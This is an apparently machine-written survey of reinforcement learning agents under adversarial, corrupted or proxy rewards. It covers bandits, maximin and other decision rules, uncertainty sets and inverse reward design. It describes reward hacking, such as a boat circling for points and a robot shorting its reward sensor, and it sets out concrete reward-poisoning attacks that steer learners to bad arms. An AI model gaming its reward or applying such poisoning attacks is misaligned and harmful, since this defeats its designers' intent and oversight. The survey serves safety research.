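# Designing AI agents that act safely when their rewards may be adversarial or unknown

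## Why an agent may be unable to trust its rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns what to do from numerical feedback. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and over many rounds it shifts towards actions that have brought high rewards. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on everything it has seen so far, and may involve chance. The *reward mechanism* is whatever determines the reward after an action. It could be a scoring program, a person pressing a button, a trained model that imitates such a person, or another agent with its own aims.

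Most of the theory assumes that the reward mechanism, though it may be noisy, follows fixed statistical laws that the agent can learn by trial and error. The agent then maximises the *expected reward*, the average over all the randomness in the policy and the mechanism. A smaller body of work considers agents whose reward mechanism may be hostile, corrupted or only partly known. These agents choose the policy with the highest guaranteed reward, even when another policy is expected to earn more on average.

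### A case with two arms

The simplest setting for this problem is the *bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, called "arms" after the lever of a slot machine. Each arm gives a reward when chosen, and the agent sees only that reward, not what the other arms would have given.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning from partial descriptions of the environment. Each pull pays either 1 or 0. Before every round, something sets the chance that arm 1 pays 1 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the chance that arm 2 does anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent knows only these ranges. The chances might follow a pattern, drift, or respond to the agent's past choices, so a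 good run on one arm is no evidence about the next round.

This kind of uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities, is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities anyway, because it expresses all its uncertainty as a probability distribution. If its prior (the distribution it holds before any evidence) favours worlds where arm 1 gives more reward, it pulls arm 1; with a different prior it pulls arm 2. Aryal and colleagues ran Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on a single corner of the allowed ranges. They concede that an agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would pick arm 2, whose range has the higher midpoint (0.6 against 0.5). The case therefore shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on an assumption that can't be derived from the ranges, but it doesn't show that the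 agent chooses badly.

The other approach is to look at the worst case the ranges allow. The average reward could be as low as 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, and the worst case for any random mixture of the two is in between. A policy's *guarantee* is the lowest expected reward it can get from any mechanism the agent considers possible, so always pulling arm 2 has the highest guarantee, 0.4. *Maximin* is the rule of choosing the policy with the highest guarantee, and the *adversary* is the real or imagined opponent who picks the worst mechanism still allowed.

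*Regret* measures how much less an agent earned than some benchmark would have earned, so a regret figure means little unless the benchmark is specified. Suppose the benchmark is the better arm in each round. An agent that always pulls arm 2 then has an expected regret of at most 0.3 a round (when expected rewards are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2), while one that always pulls arm 1 can have an expected regret of 0.5 (when they are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2). Against a lower benchmark of 0.4 a round, the agent that always pulls arm 2 has no expected regret.

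If arm 1 in fact yields 0.7 in every round and arm 2 yields 0.4, the maximin agent still chooses arm 2 and forgoes 0.3 a round. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct behaviour, because a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then give low rewards once the agent switches. That defence holds as long as the reward ranges are accurate. If there is no adversary and the designers specified wider ranges than the facts warranted, the agent forgoes that reward without any benefit.

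### Hostile rewards and proxy rewards

Talk of "adversarial rewards" tends to run together two quite different problems.

With a *hostile reward*, the number the agent observes is what its designers care about, but whoever or whatever sets it may be working against the agent. Suppose the two arms pay out money and the owner wants money. An opponent may decide when the arms pay, but any money the agent receives is still what the owner wants.

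A *proxy reward* is an observed number that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a news site might reward an agent for clicks while wanting informed readers. The agent can then earn a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not want, even if nobody is malicious. This is called *reward hacking*. Someone may also falsify the number on its way to the agent, so that the observed reward differs from the real one. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes such falsified rewards from the adversarially chosen rewards studied in older work, noting that the latter are still real rewards that the learner wants to maximise.

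A worst-case rule directly addresses hostile rewards, but it helps with proxy rewards only if the *uncertainty set* (the collection of reward functions or environments that the agent treats as possible) contains the intended reward. In the two-armed case, suppose the arms are two styles of headline and each click earns a reward of 1. Arm 1 is sober. It draws a click at least 30% of the time, and everyone who clicks learns something. Arm 2 is clickbait. It draws a click 40% to 80% of the time but leaves a reader better informed only 10% of the time. Maximin over the click ranges picks arm 2, which guarantees 0.4 clicks per headline but informs only one reader in ten. Now suppose the designers had told the agent that the true worth of arm 2 might lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The same rule would then pick arm 1, and its guarantee of 0.3 would apply to informing readers, which is what the designers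 wanted. The agent could not have learned from click data alone that it needed the wider set.

Protection against hostile rewards also does not extend to falsified ones. Some bandit algorithms guarantee low regret even when rewards are arbitrary. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) describes an attacker who targets these algorithms, altering the observed rewards so that the learner will always pick a bad arm. The guarantee applies only to the rewards the learner observes, so if the attacker makes the worse arm look best, a learner with low regret will pull it nearly every time.

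### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian agent may never learn how its reward mechanism works if its hypotheses leave out the true environment. Such an agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a prior probability, then updates on what it sees. The standard results about Bayesian agents assume *realizability*, which means that the true environment is among those the agent considers. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains this condition through the "grain of truth", the requirement that the prior give the true hypothesis some probability above zero. If the prior meets this requirement and the agent keeps to one policy, its predictions of what happens under that policy eventually become accurate. If the prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability, the predictions may never become accurate.

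Gelb gives the example of a learner that watches coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Its forecast probability of heads on the next flip is therefore (heads seen + 1) / (flips seen + 2). If the flips do come from such a coin, the forecast converges to the true bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the assumption is false, but the forecast still settles at a tolerable one half. The forecast never settles if each run is twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After 127 flips, the learner has seen 85 heads and forecasts heads with probability 0.67, but the next 128 flips are all tails. It then forecasts heads with probability 0.33, and the next 256 flips are all heads.

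This is worse than ordinary error because the learner is confident each time it is wrong. The standard deviation of its beliefs about the bias works out to about 0.04 after 127 flips and about 0.03 after 255. So it is first nearly certain that the bias is close to two thirds, then even more certain that it is close to one third. It will keep swinging between the two for ever, slightly more certain each time, because none of its hypotheses allows a sequence with changing runs and the evidence can only move it from one wrong hypothesis to another.

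Designers may be unable to give an agent the right hypothesis because, as Gelb argues, an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has. The physical world is far larger than any agent in it and includes the agent's own hardware, so a complete description of the world would have to contain a complete description of the agent along with everything else. Other agents make the problem worse. If someone has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of that person, because that model would have to contain a perfect model of Bob.

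*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives more everyday examples. A household robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities. But it can at best describe the people in the house with a set of distributions, and they may also change their behaviour because of what the robot did last week. An AI system managing a portfolio trades against actors who study its past behaviour to profit from it. Reward mechanisms are often hard to predict in the same way, since a person or another agent may be giving the reward.

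The clearest failure occurs when something can predict the agent's behaviour. Gelb describes a betting game in which an agent, Omega, asks Bob one of two yes-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". Bob may decline to bet. If he bets, he wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one, so he expects to gain an average of 5 cents per bet. But Omega is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's replies, and it asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. If the questions are independent, Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so against a perfect Omega he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1). Bob has the correct odds for each question, but he has no hypothesis about how his own replies affect which one he is asked. An agent that evaluates bets by their worst case over the ways Omega might choose questions declines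 and loses nothing.

A comment under Gelb's essay disputes the step from "cannot compute" to "cannot learn". Suppose an unknown function labels each graph (a set of points with links between some of them) with either the size of the largest group in which all points link to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are very hard to compute in general. Yet a single query can identify the function, because a graph with every possible link will be labeled with the number of points in the first case and with 1 in the second. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and doubts that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right for agents acting in the real world. But for an agent inside a simulator or at an unrigged slot machine, the hypotheses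 can include an exact description of the environment (realizability), and worst-case reasoning then gives up reward for very little benefit.

### Steering a learner through its rewards

Being wrong about the reward mechanism matters more because the error is not hard to exploit, at least in bandits. Jun and colleagues placed an attacker between the world and a learning algorithm. In each round, the learner pulls an arm. The attacker sees the arm and its true reward, subtracts some amount (possibly zero), and passes the result to the learner. The attacker wants the learner to pull one chosen inferior arm almost always, while keeping the total subtracted small. It does not know the arms' true average rewards.

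One of the two victims was *ε-greedy*, an algorithm that usually pulls the arm with the best average so far and now and then pulls one at random. The attack leaves the target arm alone. Whenever the learner pulls a different arm, the attacker subtracts just enough to push that arm's running average below the target's, with a margin for sampling error. From then on the learner returns to the better arm only in its random rounds, so the attacker seldom has to act. If the learner explores less and less over time, as it usually does, the total cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. (Inflating the target arm instead would mean paying in nearly every round.)

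In the simulation, the better arm gave an average reward of 0.1 and the target arm gave 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target arm 9,994 times with the attack and 6 times without it. The other learner attacked was UCB, which adds a bonus to arms it has tried less often. Over 10 million rounds, it pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds with the attack and in 156 rounds without it.

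These are toy simulations in which the attacker could subtract any amount from any reward. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) studies a much weaker attacker, which cannot alter genuine feedback and can only insert a limited number of fake interactions with rewards in the normal range. It still biases the learner, and the amount of tampering it needs grows more slowly than the number of rounds. However, the learner accepts all feedback without filtering, which a well-run system would not do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) applies the same line of attack to the human preference data used to train language models.

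*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a defence against reward tampering. It took a transformer that learns bandit problems from its context and trained it for 20 rounds against attackers that were learning at the same time, which made it more robust to them. The paper scored the transformer on the clean rewards, which is the right choice because an agent misled by tampering can still score very well on the tampered rewards.

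All of these attacks falsify the feedback, but an adversary can also steer a learner with truthful feedback. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed this in people. Players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would give a reward, and the game kept to that decision. The adversary also had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not simply withhold rewards from one of them. It was a reinforcement learner, trained against a neural network that had been trained to imitate 484 earlier players.

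Against 157 new players it got its target square chosen 70% of the time, where indifference would give 50%. Against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running value for each action, an adversary trained in the same way reached 73.4%. The tactic is simple once one sees it. The adversary puts rewards on the target square when the player is likely to choose it, and uses up the other square's rewards when the player is unlikely to look there. (*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since put language models through an adversarial two-armed task as well.)

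Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition that provides better evidence on whether steering people's choices also reduces the rewards they get. It used the same rule of 25 rewards per side over 100 choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their winning entry and the results from 3,521 players. Their algorithm placed rewards on the target side in a pattern that players could follow, and broke the pattern whenever a player tried the other side. Players chose the target side 69.8% of the time. Those who split their choices roughly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6.

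That last figure deserves a comparison. A player who picks one side at the start and never leaves it collects exactly 25 rewards, whatever the adversary does, because the rules put 25 there. So the players who leaned to one side did slightly worse, on average, than they would have done by ignoring all feedback. The even-handed ones did better than 25, which is what a player gives up by insisting on the certain amount. (Nobody assigned players to be even-handed, so some of the gap may reflect who they were.)

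### The safety property

Staying on one side for 25 rewards and staying on arm 2 for 0.4 a round are guarantees of the same form. Write *U* for the uncertainty set, *π* for the policy, *R* for the outcome of interest and *v* for a level. The policy is safe in the sense used by worst-case methods if

E[*R* | *π*, *m*] ≥ *v* for every reward mechanism *m* in *U*.

This means that the expected outcome is at least a stated level for every reward mechanism in a stated set. In the two-armed case, *R* is the average payout per round, *U* contains every mechanism that keeps both arms' chances of paying out within their ranges, *π* is "always pull arm 2", and *v* is 0.4. Each pull of arm 2 pays out with a chance of at least 0.4, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds and how the mechanism reacts to it, so the expected average is at least 0.4.

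Appel and Kosoy state the property for agents that must also learn which constraints their environment obeys. They define the expectation over a set of distributions as the smallest expectation in the set, and measure regret against the *maximin value*, the highest worst-case reward that any action offers under the true constraints. Over *T* rounds, the agent receives in expectation at least *T* times the maximin value, minus its regret. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, any shortfall from the maximin value per round shrinks towards zero.

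The property concerns expectations, so a single run can still go badly: ten pulls of arm 2 at its worst all yield nothing about 0.6% of the time. It covers only *R*, so if *R* counts clicks, the guarantee is about clicks. It also holds only within *U*. If arm 2's chance of yielding a reward drops to 0.2, the guarantee of 0.4 no longer holds, and no smaller guarantee automatically replaces it. Making *U* very large does not solve this problem, because if both arms might yield anything from 0 to 1, every policy has a guarantee of 0, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one arm to the other.

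## Describing what the reward mechanism may do

A designer first defines the uncertainty set *U* by deciding what kind of process sets the rewards and how far that process may depart from what the designer expects. The kind of process limits what the agent can learn from the rewards.

### From fixed rewards to predictors

The easiest mechanism to handle is *fixed but unknown*, meaning that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Once the agent has tried each action in each situation, it knows all the rewards.

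A *random* mechanism draws each reward from a fixed distribution. One reward is weak evidence of the distribution's mean, but the average of many rewards is a good estimate of it. For an arm whose rewards are 0 or 1, the standard error of that estimate is at most 0.05 after 100 pulls and 0.005 after 10,000.

A *drifting* mechanism changes its reward distribution over time, whatever the agent does. The agent can still learn if the designer can bound the speed of change. Suppose an arm's chance of giving a reward changes by at most 0.001 a round. If the agent pulls that arm 100 times in a row and averages the results to estimate the current chance, drift can put the estimate off by up to about 0.05, and sampling error can add about as much again. Averaging over more pulls would reduce the sampling error but increase the error from drift. Without a bound on the speed, the agent can't rely on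 past rewards to predict the next one.

Some mechanisms are *wrong in some states*, where a state is the situation the agent is in. The observed reward there differs from the one the designers intend. Revisiting such a state doesn't help, because a faulty sensor may give the same wrong number each time. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) treats a milder case, in which the agent sees, at random, either a genuine reward or a number that an adversary chose at each step. If genuine rewards are in the majority everywhere, an agent that discounts outliers can still roughly estimate each true average reward.

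A mechanism may also *react to past actions*, as traders do when they study a fund's previous trades. The agent sees only the rewards along the one history it produced. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 until the agent has pulled it three times in a row, and then gives nothing. An agent that alternates between arms will get the full reward from this arm every time, but won't learn what would happen if it kept pulling it. It can find out only by trying, and it can use what it learns only if the mechanism follows the same rule next time.

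The hardest mechanism *predicts the agent's policy*. Two agents can pull the same arms in the same order and still earn different rewards because one chose at random and the other followed a schedule. Omega, the opponent in the betting game, is a mechanism of this kind, as is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which fills two boxes according to the choice it predicts.

Apart from corruption, each kind of mechanism includes the easier kinds as special cases. For example, a random mechanism with no spread is fixed, and a drifting mechanism with no drift is random. A designer who is unsure which kind applies can therefore assume a harder one, but the agent then can't make the inferences that the easier kind would have allowed.

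### Friends and foes

An environment that predicts the agent's policy need not be hostile. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) defines an environment's attitude by how it reacts to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities behind the agent's choices and not just the choices themselves.

In their main example, a bandit secretly places one reward behind one of two arms in each round, and the agent gets it by picking that arm. An indifferent bandit chooses arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6, whatever the agent's strategy. A reactive bandit knows something about the strategy and moves away from these baseline probabilities, at a cost that grows with the distance. Write *Q*(*z*) for the baseline probability of placement *z*, and *G*(*z*) for the average reward that the agent's strategy would earn if the reward were at *z*. The bandit's best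 response is then to use placement *z* with a probability proportional to

*Q*(*z*) · exp(*β* · *G*(*z*)).

A positive *β* gives a friendly bandit, which shifts the reward towards the arm the agent tends to pick, and a negative *β* gives an adversarial one, which shifts the reward away from that arm. The size of *β* determines how far the bandit can shift the reward, and when *β* is zero the bandit is indifferent.

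Ortega and Legg ran four such bandits, one indifferent (*β* = 0), one friendly (*β* = 1) and two adversarial (*β* = −1 and −2), against two strategies for 1,000 rounds. One strategy flipped a fair coin each round. The other pulled arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for the remaining 500. Both pull each arm about equally often, so an environment that didn't respond to the strategy would give them about the same reward. By the formula, the coin-flipper's expected reward is 0.50 a round from every bandit, because its strategy has no pattern to exploit. The scheduled strategy's expected reward is 0.50 from the indifferent bandit, 0.72 from the friendly one, and 0.28 and 0.13 respectively from the two adversarial ones.

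An agent therefore earns more by randomising against a foe and by being predictable with a friend. Always pulling arm 2 would earn 0.80 a round from the friendly bandit. An agent that flips coins instead because it fears a foe earns 0.30 less a round. Against the strongest foe, an agent that always pulls arm 2 earns only 0.17 a round.

The agent can sometimes detect which case it is in by looking only at the rounds in which it pulled arm 1 and comparing how often the reward was there under the two strategies. With the indifferent bandit, the reward is there 40% of the time under both. With the strongest foe, it is there 40% of the time when the agent flips coins and about 8% of the time when the agent always pulls arm 1. Ortega and Legg state the general test in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the agent's strategy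 carries information about the environment's response after accounting for the action taken, the environment must have some access to that strategy.

The test works only if the environment's attitude stays the same while the agent experiments, but a patient opponent can behave well until the experiments stop. The definition also covers only reactions, so an opponent who fixes poor rewards in advance and never responds counts as indifferent. A designer who uses *β* to describe the uncertainty set, for example by allowing every value from −2 to 0, therefore still has to specify which baselines are possible.

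### Intervals and balls

The simplest uncertainty set is a range for each reward, as in the two-armed case. The limits may come from a contract, a technical specification, or data. If an arm gave a reward in 208 of 400 pulls, the 95% confidence interval for its reward rate is about 0.47 to 0.57. But that interval assumes a random mechanism, and an adversary need not stay within it.

Another common choice is a ball around an estimated reward function. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, allow every reward function within a chosen distance of the one used in training and look for the policy with the best worst case. The choice of distance measure matters as much as the radius. Suppose an agent estimates that two arms each give a reward of 0.6, and the radius is 0.1. If distance means the largest error on any one arm, the adversary can lower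 both arms by 0.1, so every policy guarantees 0.5. If it means straight-line distance, the adversary must lower one arm less to lower the other more, and an even mixture guarantees about 0.53.

Liu and colleagues also show that several existing methods correspond to different choices of uncertainty set. One is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent minimises a loss while keeping certain harms below fixed limits. Under mild conditions, this is the same problem as playing against an adversary who sets a penalty rate for each harm. The uncertainty set then contains penalty rates and does not represent uncertainty about the world.

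A ball around the observed reward makes sense when that reward is roughly right everywhere. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reject this assumption because all their examples violate it. In one, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The observed reward for this was high, but the intended reward was zero. A ball wide enough to include that error would also allow errors of the same size when the boat races properly.

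### What a designer's proxy leaves open

A better-shaped set can come from asking which reward functions fit the feedback. There are usually many. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *partial identifiability* for cases where several reward functions are equally plausible given the demonstrations or comparisons that people have provided. (A related construction admits every reward function that correlates well enough with the proxy.)

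*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a hand-written reward function. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and checks it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about, and her reward function gives the robot no reason to avoid the lava.

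Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the maps she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Rewards in their model are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. If *w* is the vector of true weights and *φ* is the vector of average feature counts that the proxy produces in training, then

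P(proxy | *w*) ∝ exp(*c* · *w*·*φ*),

where *c* expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution over *w*. The expensive part is the normalising constant, because it depends on how well every other proxy Alice might have written would have done, and each of those requires solving a planning problem. They therefore approximate it.

Alice's maps contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in them and is equally consistent with her proxy. The robot therefore ends up confident that dirt is better than grass but appropriately uncertain about lava.

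To plan under this uncertainty, the robot draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst case over the sample. Maximising the expected reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it amounts to planning with the average weights as if they were certain. The robot can take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one sampled vector scores lava −10 and swamp +1, and another scores lava +1 and swamp −10. A path across one cell of each has a worst case of −9 taken as a whole, but −20 taken step by step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because it combines penalties that no single reward function assigns, but it did much better in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because it needs only one sampled vector that penalises lava, whereas the whole-path version needs the sample to include one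 vector that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a zero point. Suppose the designer shifts the features so that option 2 scores zero under every weight vector. The robot will then choose option 2 unless option 1 beats it under all of them. Making option 1 the zero point instead can reverse the preference, even though the options haven't changed. One remedy is to set the starting position to zero, so that the robot stays put when its estimates vary widely. Another is to set the average behaviour from training to zero, so that the robot falls back on what it would have done there. The training baseline did best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim slightly differently, as choosing actions whose rewards have low variance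 across the sampled weights.

The experiments used grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in testing. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each cell. All the methods did worse when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. In another variant, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but then one read a new kind of cell as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

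The resulting uncertainty set is sensible but limited, because it contains only the sampled weight vectors. If 5% of the posterior lies on vectors that heavily penalise lava, 50 independent samples will miss all of them about 8% of the time. The method also needs the true reward function, or something close to it, among its hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. Finally, the robot is cautious about anything unfamiliar, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

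### Sets that leave no good policy

All these constructions assume some link between what the agent sees and what its designers want. Everitt and colleagues show what happens without one. They define a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, which has states, actions and rules for moving between states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. For example, a household robot might short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is.

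Suppose the agent considers every true reward function and every corruption function possible. Then every environment has a possible twin in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and the corruption function undoes this swap before acting as it did in the original. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. But its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that earns more in one earns less in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret, measured against an optimal policy that knows the environment, is therefore at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

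The robot's shower reward may be false, but the reward for baking cakes may be false instead, in which case the robot should stay in the shower. Everitt and colleagues admit that the result is not surprising. It is useful because it shows that the designer must specify how the observed reward relates to the true one.

The basic assumption is that observed rewards are correct in some states, which are known to be safe, and that at most *q* of the remaining risky states are corrupt. This does not ensure that a Bayesian agent performs well, even if it can reach every state, can stay in any of them, and has plenty of good states available. Once it has seen every observed reward, a Bayesian agent with almost any prior settles on a favourite state. There is an environment with the same observed rewards in which that favourite has the lowest true reward and some unpromising state has a true reward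 of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt. With 100 risky states, the agent's regret approaches 0.99 a step. Treating the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does not prevent the failure, because the agent never gets any further evidence.

One way to restore a guarantee is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, it might ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward function if it can check each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, at most *q* of the reports can be wrong, so the majority must be right. The agent's average regret per step then falls to zero over time. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent observes rewards of 0 for the first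 and 1 for the second. If it observes both rewards from both states, they must be correct, because at least one state is not corrupt. If it observes each state's reward only from that state, the true rewards could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

This works only if the error depends on where the agent is. A supervisor who is mistaken about showers will give the same wrong answer in every room, so the majority vote will also be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of judgement probably require different assumptions.

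Another way is to optimise less hard, which needs no extra feedback. A *quantilising* agent explores every state, then picks a random one whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states and at most one is corrupt. The recommended threshold is 1 − √(1/1000), or about 0.97. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common enough for about 32 states to pass it. The agent picks the corrupt state at most about 3% of the time and otherwise gets a true reward of at least 0.97, so its average regret is at most about 0.06 a step. The guarantee fails if good states are rare, because the corrupt state may then be the only one above the threshold.

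Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a related result for an agent that receives no information about the true reward at all. He measures *proportional regret*, the share of the attainable value that a policy loses:

(best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value).

This is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Replacing a reward function with its negation swaps the best and the worst, so a policy that loses a share *x* under one loses 1 − *x* under the other. One of the two must be at least a half. Every policy therefore has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half whenever the uncertainty set contains both a reward function and its negation. (Rescaling the negation or adding a constant makes no difference.)

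His example has two states that the agent can move between freely. One candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 per step in state A and nothing in state B, and the other does the reverse. An agent that always stays in A loses all of the attainable value if the second function is true. If it spends a share *p* of its time in A, it loses 1 − *p* of that value under the first function and *p* under the second. The agent therefore minimizes its worst-case loss by setting *p* to one half, which it can do by alternating between the states. It then loses half of the attainable value whichever function is true.

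Turner's theorem limits how close a policy can come to the best available policy, but a policy that falls short may still earn an acceptable reward. For example, the two-armed bandit with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8 satisfies the theorem's condition, because its set allows average payoffs of 0.3 and 0.8, and also of 0.7 and 0.4, and the second pair is a rescaled negation of the first. Every policy there risks losing at least half of the difference between the arms' average payoffs, yet always pulling arm 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round.

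The bound also weakens if the agent can learn the true reward later. If a supervisor corrects the agent after *t* steps, and the agent can always return to its starting state within *k* steps, Turner shows that its worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − *γ*^(*t*+*k*), where *γ* is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With *γ* = 0.99, this limit is about 0.10 when *t* + *k* = 10 and exceeds one half when *t* + *k* reaches 69. He also assumes that the supervisor can install any policy and that the agent does not resist, which he calls optimistic.

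Later correction doesn't help if the agent has already made an irreversible choice. An agent that must commit to one of two branches at the start loses everything attainable if the true reward favours the other branch. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a version called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Most guarantees in the literature avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone periodically resets it. The paper instead lets the agent ask a mentor for help.

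### Recognising a bad set

If a set is too wide, very different policies have the same guarantee, as with two arms that might both yield anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if Alice, as a precaution, assumes that any terrain, even dirt, could be as bad as lava could be. A path through the lava then has the same worst case as an equally long path around it. If the starting position is the zero point, the robot will probably not move at all. A designer can check whether a set is too wide by computing the guarantees of a few policies that ought to differ, including one that does nothing.

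It is harder to notice that a set is too narrow. Sometimes the data show it. If arm 2 really gives a reward at least 40% of the time, 1,000 pulls should yield about 400 or more rewards, and a total of 330 would be over four standard deviations too low. But the boat in the lagoon collects points that the game really does award, so its score is consistent with the assumption that points measure racing, and someone has to watch the race to see the problem. The guarantee doesn't reveal the problem either. Removing mechanisms from a set can never lower its guarantee, so a designer who compares sets by their guarantees will favour the narrowest.

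## Choosing a decision rule

To choose an action, an agent needs a decision rule as well as an uncertainty set. Two agents with the same set can act differently if one judges actions by the average over the set and the other by the set's worst member. Around 1950, statisticians and economists proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are missing or doubtful, and designers of cautious agents still draw on them.

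### Four rules

Let *V*(*π*, *m*) stand for the expected outcome of policy *π* under reward mechanism *m*.

The standard rule is to maximise *expected value under a prior*. The agent gives every mechanism in *U* a probability *P*(*m*) and picks the policy with the highest

Σ *P*(*m*) · *V*(*π*, *m*).

The best-known defence of maximising *expected utility* comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Expected utility is expected value with each outcome measured by how much the person wants it. Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain postulates acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and maximised expected utility.

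Maximin needs no prior. It picks the policy with the highest

min over *m* in *U* of *V*(*π*, *m*).

The rule comes from game theory. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) made it a general rule for statistical decisions. Wald minimised the largest loss, so statisticians call the rule "minimax".

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each policy with what the agent could have earned had it known the mechanism. Write *V*\*(*m*) for the most that any policy can earn under *m*. The rule picks the policy with the lowest

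max over *m* in *U* of [*V*\*(*m*) − *V*(*π*, *m*)].

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the fourth rule, also in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The designer sets a weight *α* between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the policy with the highest

*α* · (best case) + (1 − *α*) · (worst case),

where the two cases are the highest and lowest values of *V*(*π*, *m*) over the set. With *α* = 0 this is maximin, and with *α* = 1 the agent looks only at the best case.

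### The interval bandit under each rule

Aryal and colleagues describe a two-armed bandit whose rewards range from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. Maximin always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least 0.4. Other rules may mix the arms, so let *x* be the probability of pulling arm 1.

Minimax regret depends on two extreme cases. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 whenever it pulls arm 2, so its expected regret is 0.3(1 − *x*). If they are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 whenever it pulls arm 1, so its expected regret is 0.5*x*. Raising *x* lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at *x* = 0.375. The worst expected regret is then 0.1875, compared with 0.3 for always pulling arm 2, but the guarantee drops from 0.4 to 0.3625 (0.375 × 0.3 + 0.625 × 0.4).

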